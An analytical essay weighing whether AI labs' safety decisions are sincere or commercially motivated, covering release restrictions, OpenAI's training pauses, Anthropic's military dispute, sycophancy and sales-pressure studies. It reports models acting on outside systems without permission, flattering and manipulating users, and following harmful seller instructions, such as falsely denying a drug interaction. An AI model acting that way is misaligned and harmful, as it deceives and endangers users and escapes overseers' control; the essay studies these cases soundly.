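In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could fluently continue a passage of text for several paragraphs, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

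The early evidence was mostly samples of the model's writing, which showed that it was fluent but not that anyone would misuse it. Over the following months, a team at Cornell found that many readers judged the model's articles credible, and a group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University had by then built and published a similar model, so the restriction could not have been effective for much longer.

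Many AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and some complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't study. The decision to withhold the model doesn't show whether the accusation was right, because OpenAI had no product and so lost no sales. Publicity was useful to OpenAI in 2019 because it needed money. It set up its for-profit arm that March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Holding the model back did OpenAI little harm beyond losing the goodwill of other researchers.

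### Nine weeks without a public Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, a few weeks after a data leak revealed that the model existed. It was much better than earlier models at finding weaknesses in software, and Anthropic at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

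Anthropic instead offered the model to selected organizations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the program began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, according to the model comparison site LLM Stats. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or roughly $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organizations, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

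Anthropic said it withheld Mythos to give defenders a head start. That reason is specific enough to be tested, and Anthropic published a good deal to support it, including a technical account of the model's abilities and its safety test results. It said Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. The partners were well placed to notice if that was untrue. The number of flaws they fixed before attackers had a similar tool would show whether the head start worked better than the number found.

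Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners' software could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*). Several of the original partners were also Anthropic's investors or suppliers, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell its models through their cloud services. Anyone choosing the companies whose software matters most would have picked those three, even though including them looks like favoritism. Google is also a direct competitor, which Anthropic would have been unlikely to invite if it only wanted to keep its lead.

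Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to withhold the model, according to LLM Stats. If so, the decision to withhold it is somewhat better evidence of caution than following a rule would have been.

On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, a model of the same class with extra safeguards around hacking and biology. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, called the release "deliberately more conservative" in an interview cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If the safeguards took nine weeks to build, a shorter delay would not have served its purpose, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they did. Fortune noted that the release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. That timing would have suited the company, but Anthropic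 may simply have released the model when the safeguards were finished.

The cost of the nine weeks without general sale depends on how many more customers would have bought Mythos. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $8 billion over nine weeks. If general sale had raised revenue by 10%, which is a guess, Anthropic gave up about $0.8 billion in sales. The real figure may be much lower, because Anthropic might not have had enough computing capacity to serve Mythos to everyone in April. A more powerful model usually needs more computing for each answer, and by the summer Anthropic was paying heavily for short-term capacity.

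The sales figures show no sign of a large loss either. On June 12, after the US government raised national security concerns, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. It restored full access on July 1. The public could buy a model of this class for only about three days of the second quarter, yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter. The suspension is poor evidence of Anthropic's priorities because the government was pressing for it.

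OpenAI expanded its own program for cyber defenders and was selling GPT-6 Astra by September. But Fortune described Fable 5 as the first widespread release from this more powerful class of models. So, unlike with the first Claude, Anthropic does not seem to have been catching up with a competitor when it ended the restriction.

In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still offers the version with fewer safeguards only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, from $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original price. This restriction costs Anthropic less than the original one did, because most customers can buy Fable instead.

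### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, after incidents in which its models acted on outside systems without permission. It also slowed development of Astra during the same period, as its safety framework required.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| When | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Announced in late September, ended October 1 |
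| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research and product work | Sales of existing models, including Astra |
| What changed | Wider monitoring and stronger isolation of research systems | No internet access during frontier training |

Customers would have noticed little of OpenAI's first training pause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that work on customer-facing products continued throughout. According to Yicai's Chinese business report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect only more distant releases.

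OpenAI tried to restrict only what it had to. After the first incident, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately and let that work resume when it met the new security standard. It moved safety research to the new systems first. In mid-August, its largest planned training run and a good deal of work involving Astra were still on hold.

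OpenAI explained its new safeguards in some detail but gave outsiders no way to confirm that its systems met the standard when training resumed. Yicai quoted readers who complained that the company was asking them to trust its own judgement.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is about 0.2% of OpenAI's revenue for the quarter to June. The new monitoring, which adds overhead of about 20%, matters more because OpenAI has to keep paying for it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company said it would not pass this cost directly to customers. The cost should therefore reduce OpenAI's margins unless prices rise for some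 other reason.

A pause in training can also free computing capacity for customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11, Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. OpenAI may not have been able to switch its research chips to serving customers during the second pause, but if it could, doing so would have offset some of the pause's cost.

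OpenAI had business reasons both for and against slowing its research. Its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and Yicai reported that some shareholders were disappointed by how far its growth lagged behind Anthropic's. Slowing research was unlikely to please them. But OpenAI was also losing senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and even a company that cared only about profit would want to keep such people. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate and that more researchers would have left without a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

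The delay to Astra is better evidence than either pause in training because it affected something OpenAI was about to sell. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 at the time and said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI announced the slowdown on August 7 and was selling Astra by September 11, so the delay after the announcement was at most five weeks. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $3.8 billion every five weeks. If the delay cost it a tenth of that five-week revenue, which is again a guess, it lost about $380 million, or three days of its expected cash burn for the year.

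When the second pause became public, OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and predicted that it would have to stop again, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI had announced new safeguards about a month before this pause, which suggests that the first set was incomplete. It went further in October, when it said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November it added that a central system could halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These measures are more useful than the pauses themselves, because two weeks without training improves safety only if the company uses the time to fix something.

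### Anthropic's refusal of unrestricted military use

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year, $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic accepted most military work, including foreign intelligence and partially autonomous weapons. It prohibited two uses, described in a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

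In January 2026 the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The government cancelled the contract, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" to the department, and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days. The department finished removing Claude in October.

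Two courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights, as Nolan reported. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that a 2018 law on the security of government purchases allowed the exclusion and that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk. The courts considered parallel designations, so the California ruling doesn't automatically cancel the one the appeals court upheld.

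On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In the latest assessment, from November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

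Anthropic's refusal fits its stated reason closely. It ruled out two uses, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and continued to allow the rest, so it is hard to think of a milder restriction that would have protected the same principles. Test results could help settle the objection to autonomous weapons, since researchers can measure how often a model picks the wrong target, but not the objection to mass surveillance, which is about civil liberties. Defenders of the department can reply that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful uses to make of a weapon or software. That is a serious argument, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic was sincere.

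The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size. If payments were spread evenly, about $135 million remained unpaid, or about 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. New commercial business worth 0.7% of a year's revenue at that quarter's rate would have replaced it. Anthropic may well have won that much from customers who admired the refusal, but its sales figures don't show why people bought Claude.

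The larger cost was the risk of losing other customers. A company that supplies the military has to keep Claude out of that work, and may find it simpler to use another AI supplier for everything. If Anthropic saw a 5% chance of losing a fifth of its revenue (both numbers are invented), the expected loss at the first-quarter rate of $18.8 billion a year would have been $188 million a year, on top of the contract. No loss that large occurred, and revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. But Anthropic didn't know that in February, and its motives are better judged by what it could reasonably have feared then.

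Some of the damage may also last. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers who might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Lawyers have their own reasons to include such warnings, but the department has spent months replacing Claude, and a court victory for Anthropic would not oblige it to buy Claude again.

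### Is danger a selling point?

Critics see several of these decisions as advertising. A lab that calls its model too dangerous to sell is also telling investors and future customers that the model is extraordinarily capable, and few people can check that claim while the lab withholds it. Withholding the model also makes access a privilege, so buyers are already waiting when the lab eventually sells a safer version.

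Researchers made roughly this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019. After OpenAI's first pause in 2026, Yicai quoted internet users who thought it might be a fashionable kind of marketing. One of them worried that labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI gave concrete reasons for its pause, so a bad training run seems an unlikely explanation here, but an outsider would find it very hard to rule out.

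The critics can be right even if the danger is real. Mythos apparently found thousands of unknown flaws, and an accurate warning about them would impress a bank's security chief more than an exaggerated one. So neither proof that a model was dangerous nor proof that the publicity helped sales would show whether the lab withheld it for the public's sake.

Defenders of the labs answer that some of the costs were real and hard to recover. Where that is true, it is a good reply, because a lab that only wanted attention would choose a cheap, visible restriction that was easy to reverse, and would avoid expenses that continued after the news coverage stopped.

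By that standard, the GPT-2 case doesn't help distinguish the two readings, and the Mythos case helps only slightly. Anthropic risked perhaps several hundred million dollars in sales, but the restriction was short, the partners were excellent potential customers, and the company could expect to sell a similar model later. The leak is weak evidence against a planned campaign, since Anthropic didn't choose when the world first heard of Mythos.

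OpenAI's announcements of its pauses are weak evidence for the same reasons. The monitoring is stronger evidence, because it uses scarce computing power every day and customers don't see it. But it also protects OpenAI from another embarrassing break-in and the lawsuits that might follow, much as Anthropic's month of extra security before a training run protected Anthropic's property. A profit-minded lab would have paid for some monitoring, though perhaps not this much.

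The Pentagon refusal is the best evidence here of whether Anthropic is committed to its stated limits or interested only in profit. Refusing to let a model spy on Americans doesn't advertise the model's power. It does advertise the company's principles, but Anthropic could have done that at much less risk than by defying a customer that could turn the rest of the government against it. To compare the likelihoods, one might guess that a company committed to its stated limits would have refused more often than not, and that a company interested only in profit would have refused perhaps one time in five or ten.

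That is evidence that Anthropic will give up money for a principle, in this case one about what a single customer could do with Claude. It is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model that all its customers wanted, particularly if a competitor was already selling one as good. The closest case to that is OpenAI's delay of Astra, which ended within five weeks.

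## How tuning for users and sellers changes a model's behaviour

Commercial pressure can affect how a model behaves as well as when it is released. Labs train chatbots partly on what users like, and businesses that build on a lab's model give it instructions about what to sell. Either practice can make the model worse for the person using it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's main model at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

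The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while the rest kept the old one, and the small group seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o "for a while", but its launch checks didn't test for it.

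OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

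The episode is fairly good evidence that OpenAI trusted signs of user approval more than its own staff's judgement. It doesn't show that anyone knowingly released a harmful model. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm that a malicious user might do, so they were unlikely to catch a model that harmed ordinary users by agreeing with them.

### How approval turns into flattery

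OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this:

1. The model writes responses to a prompt.
2. Several reward signals score each response, for example on whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The training system combines the scores, giving some more weight than others.
3. The system adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
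4. It repeats this with a very large number of prompts.

A model can learn to flatter users even if nobody asks for flattery. If users give slightly higher ratings to answers that agree with them, tuning on those ratings makes the model agree more often.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the totals are

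honest: 0.9 − 0.3w
flattering: 0.6 + 0.2w.

The model gives the honest answer as long as w is below 0.6. Suppose a lab starts with w at 0.5 and tries two changes that each add 0.07. Either change alone raises w to 0.57 and the model stays honest, but both together raise it to 0.64 and the model flatters the user. Similarly, OpenAI's early diagnosis was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Real training is less abrupt than this example because it shifts a model's habits gradually over many kinds of conversation.

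The A/B test was badly suited to catching the fault because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to win approval will do well on those measures. OpenAI overruled the testers, who were a more independent check.

### Engagement, and what OpenAI changed

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a later New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one of the first signs came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The emails came a month before the update, so restoring the previous version can't have removed the whole problem.

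According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They learned that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns and was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. In its own account, OpenAI says only that users liked the model. The two accounts are compatible, but return visits are more closely tied to revenue than users' opinions of the model are.

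The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that a Times investigation found OpenAI had optimized the chatbot to increase interaction. The Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway.

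After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems of personality, deception or reliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a rating given seconds after an answer, but users who have come to depend on a flattering chatbot may also stay satisfied for a long time.

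The promise to block launches is the most valuable of these because OpenAI could lose users by keeping it. The promise apparently doesn't cover every decline in scores, since OpenAI released GPT-5.1 that November with lower scores on emotional reliance than its predecessor.

### The lawsuits

Seven lawsuits filed in California state courts on November 6, 2025, claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. They were filed on behalf of six adults and a boy, four of whom had died by suicide. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese log of corporate incidents, reports the claims in *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, citing the Associated Press.

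Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without foundation that its products were safe. They cite the products' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone.

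On the same day, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more private suits in San Francisco, one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The group had already filed a dozen with co-counsel, and California's courts have combined many of these into a single proceeding. As of December 1, 2026, the families were still fighting in San Francisco over whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. OpenAI's post-mortem may help them show that the company knew about the risk of sycophancy, but they also have to show that the chatbot's behaviour caused the harm.

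### Whether users punish a flatterer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people do nearly the opposite of noticing sycophancy, disliking it and moving to a more candid chatbot. If people did those things, the market would correct the fault by itself and courts would matter less.

Researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Across all the sets, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

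Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then measured the effects. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots over eight rounds. Both chatbots were versions of GPT-4o, according to an earlier preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

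People who talked to the sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In the other two experiments, participants read a reply to a written dilemma, and the effects on their judgement were larger. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them.

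The comparison probably exaggerates how many users a company would lose by making its chatbot candid. The experiments had no neutral version, so some people may have preferred the flattering chatbot because the other one told them they had behaved badly. A tactful but honest chatbot might lose fewer users. Participants also had only a single conversation, after which they said what they intended to do. But OpenAI's A/B tests, which recorded what real users did, reportedly pointed in the same direction.

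Market pressure did work against the April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew within days of a public backlash. Milder sycophancy is much harder to notice. The version of GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues tested dated from November 2024, before the update, and it already sided with people whom others judged to be in the wrong. Participants called the sycophantic chatbot fair or objective about as often as the critical one. The other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology, isn't a customer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem, and their evidence supports this for flattery that users don't recognize.

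### Manipulation without a seller's instructions

Sycophancy is one of several ways a chatbot could serve its maker at a user's expense. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for six "dark patterns", or designs that push people into doing things they did not intend. The researchers wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke these patterns, and three of the tested models also judged the answers.

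On average, the models showed the pattern being tested in 48% of conversations, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The pattern most relevant to revenue was "user retention", in which a chatbot fosters a false sense of friendship. It appeared in 77% of the conversations designed to elicit it. Bias toward the developer's own brand appeared in 29% of the conversations testing for it, but GPT-4 showed it in 64%.

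DarkBench found sycophancy in only 13% of cases, far below the 51% in the Reddit quarrels, but it looked for dishonesty that reinforces a user's opinions. Cheng and colleagues counted approval of what a user had done, which a model can give even when it is careful about facts.

Kran and colleagues go too far when they conclude that some companies explicitly designed their models to favour their own products. A model could learn to do this from text about its developer without anyone intending it. The prompts were designed to elicit bad behaviour, so the percentages don't measure how often it occurs in everyday use. The researchers also could not test the models with the private instructions that each company adds to its chatbot.

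### What models do when told to sell

A business that builds a sales assistant writes its system prompt, which may contain instructions that conflict with the shopper's interests. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how eight models handled that conflict. Both work at Prolific, which recruits participants for research.

The researchers wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and commerce. In each one, the model had a catalogue in which the products with the highest margins could do the most harm, and the system prompt listed the margins. They ran every scenario at five levels of pressure, for a total of 160 cases. At the mildest commercial level, the prompt instructed the model to help customers find suitable products. At the most extreme, it included the line "Revenue is the only metric" and banned any caveat that might make a buyer hesitate.

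Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 (the tested model protected the customer) to 10 (it fully complied with the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. The table shows how often these failures happened under extreme pressure.

| Model | All scenarios | Healthcare only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
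| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% |

In one case, a customer taking blood thinners asked whether a supplement was safe. Grok 4.1 falsely replied that there were no known interactions and discouraged the customer from asking a doctor. In another, a customer wanted something to clean a filthy bathroom. Gemini 3 Pro noted in its written reasoning that the most expensive product was a potentially lethal mixture of chemicals, but recommended it anyway.

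None of the models became significantly more careful as the possible harm grew, and five became significantly less careful. The "missing red line" in the title refers to this pattern. The subject matter may explain part of it, since most of the models did worst in healthcare, where the possible harm is often greatest.

Petrova and Burden used Claude to judge Claude, which is an obvious weakness, but they checked its scores well. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also scored a set of conversations, and both gave the Claude models higher scores by about the same margin as Claude did. Human scores for 100 conversations agreed closely with Claude's.

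Petrova and Burden's claim that extreme pressure raised harmful compliance by 504% is less convincing. From the baseline average of 1.08, that increase would put the average for all eight models at about 6.5, which is hard to reconcile with failure rates of 41% or less. Commercial pressure also doesn't explain every failure. Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan how to hide a trip to Syria from their parents even under neutral instructions that put safety first.

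### Advertising inside the answer

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler and more realistic prompt than the extreme one, which few honest businesses would write. The researchers asked 23 models to act as flight-booking assistants and suggested, but did not require, that they favor certain sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between two flights, with the sponsored one costing nearly twice as much as the other.

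Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time when the user seemed well off and 49% when the user seemed poor. Some also recommended harmful services. GPT-5.1, for example, suggested a sponsor such as a predatory lender 71% of the time when the sponsor was relevant to the user's question.

Claude Opus 4.5, the model with no catastrophic failures in Petrova and Burden's test, recommended the overpriced flight 28% of the time and failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. The three models tested in both experiments ranked in the same order, with Claude best, Gemini 3 Pro second (37% for the expensive flight) and Grok 4.1 worst (83%). This suggests that the two tests measure something in common, and that a model can refuse to endanger customers but still recommend overpriced products to them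 without disclosing the sponsorship.

Users may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of these experiments on 12 models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed every model's bias toward sponsored products. The request did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored services. It also helps only users who already suspect that the advice is biased.

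ChatGPT's current advertisements appear below the answer, so these experiments do not describe them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented system that auctions space inside the answer itself. The experiments are a warning about what could happen if OpenAI or a business customer moved promotions into the text.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people respond to advertisements in chatbot answers, asks them which version of an answer flows more naturally and, separately, which makes the advertisement easier to notice. A company that trained its model only on answers to the first question could end up with advertisements that nobody notices, much as OpenAI ended up with a flattering model by training on users' approval.

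### Whether the conflict is avoidable

Claude's clean result shows that a lab can sell a leading model to businesses without letting them use it against their customers in the most dangerous ways. GPT-5.2 came close, so this probably isn't unique to one company. These results make it implausible that a model has to behave like those of the labs that did badly to be commercially useful.

Even with zero failures in 160 cases, the true failure rate could be nearly 2% if the cases were a random sample of such situations. They weren't a random sample, because the researchers invented the scenarios and another AI played the customer. The labs have since released newer models, which could be better or worse.

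The results don't match how much each lab needs revenue. Google needs revenue from AI less than OpenAI or Anthropic does, yet Gemini 3 Pro failed in 32% of scenarios. Three companies are too few to prove anything, but the difference suggests that what a lab trains its model to resist affects these results more than its need for revenue does.

This kind of resistance may even be profitable, since a shop could be sued if its chatbot lied about a drug interaction. Undisclosed sponsorship and gentle flattery are harder tests of a lab's priorities, because the business gains from the sponsorship, users enjoy the flattery, and the people harmed often don't find out.

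## What insiders and court records say

Emails and recollections from people inside a company can sometimes show why it released a model, which tests of the finished model can't. An accusation of safetywashing needs this kind of evidence more than any other, but the quality of the evidence varies a great deal. A witness under oath risks prosecution for lying and faces questions from a hostile lawyer who has read the documents. Someone who signs a public statement risks their reputation and perhaps their job. An unnamed source in a newspaper risks much less, although a good reporter will check the story with others. Sworn testimony can still be second-hand, as some of the best-known testimony about OpenAI is.

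### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk invested $38 million in OpenAI in its early years. He later accused Sam Altman and Altman's deputy, Greg Brockman, of turning to moneymaking without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in 2024, chiefly for breach of charitable trust, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had used money given for a charitable purpose to build a business. He wanted the court to undo the company's restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

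The founders' emails are probably the most useful part of the record, because they long predate the lawsuit and so weren't written to win it. In June 2015 Altman proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement." The following January Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that the lab should share less of its science as it came closer to building powerful AI, and Musk replied "Yup." By 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company. Musk wanted control of it, but Sutskever and Brockman objected that this might give him absolute power over AGI. Musk left the board in February 2018, and that December he warned the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it."

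The founders therefore wanted money on this scale to compete with Google, before they had anything to sell. This supports OpenAI's account that it pursued commerce to stay at the frontier, and weakens Musk's claim that the others hid their plans from him.

In private notes from 2017, Brockman wrote that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt," and he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. OpenAI said that Musk's side had quoted the notes out of context. The notes don't prove that a wish to be rich determined any decision, but outsiders rarely get such direct evidence that a founder was thinking about personal gain while choosing a lab's legal structure.

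In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to consider a brief they had signed on the case. They said the company's leaders had told staff that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, and had used that claim to recruit people who might otherwise have joined a rival. OpenAI answered that its nonprofit would continue to exist.

The trial settled none of this because the jury did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026). On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year limit for suing. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, complained in Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) that the case "ended on a calendar." The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict at once and said that "a substantial amount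 of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026). The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed along with the main claim, according to Local News Matters.

Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. According to DW, the judge suggested that an appeal might be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, which appeals courts seldom reopen. The verdict implies that Musk knew, or should have known, the basis of his complaint by about 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

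### Why the board removed Altman

Narayanan and Kapoor interpreted Altman's removal in November 2023 as a fight over OpenAI's shift to products. The sworn evidence from Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, does not fit that interpretation well.

In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. But most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the stories with the people they were about. He said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

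Safety is more prominent in what directors and reporters said outside the courtroom. Helen Toner, another of the four, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In an example The Wall Street Journal reported the following year, Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one.

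OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Sam Altman's removal as CEO. In March 2024 it published only a summary of the findings, which attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety or the pace of development. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days after the removal, also said that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

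These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a chief executive misreports which features have passed a safety review, the directors lose both their trust in him and their ability to oversee safety. But none of the accounts describes a board trying to stop a particular product, so the episode is fairly weak evidence that revenue overrode caution at OpenAI in 2023.

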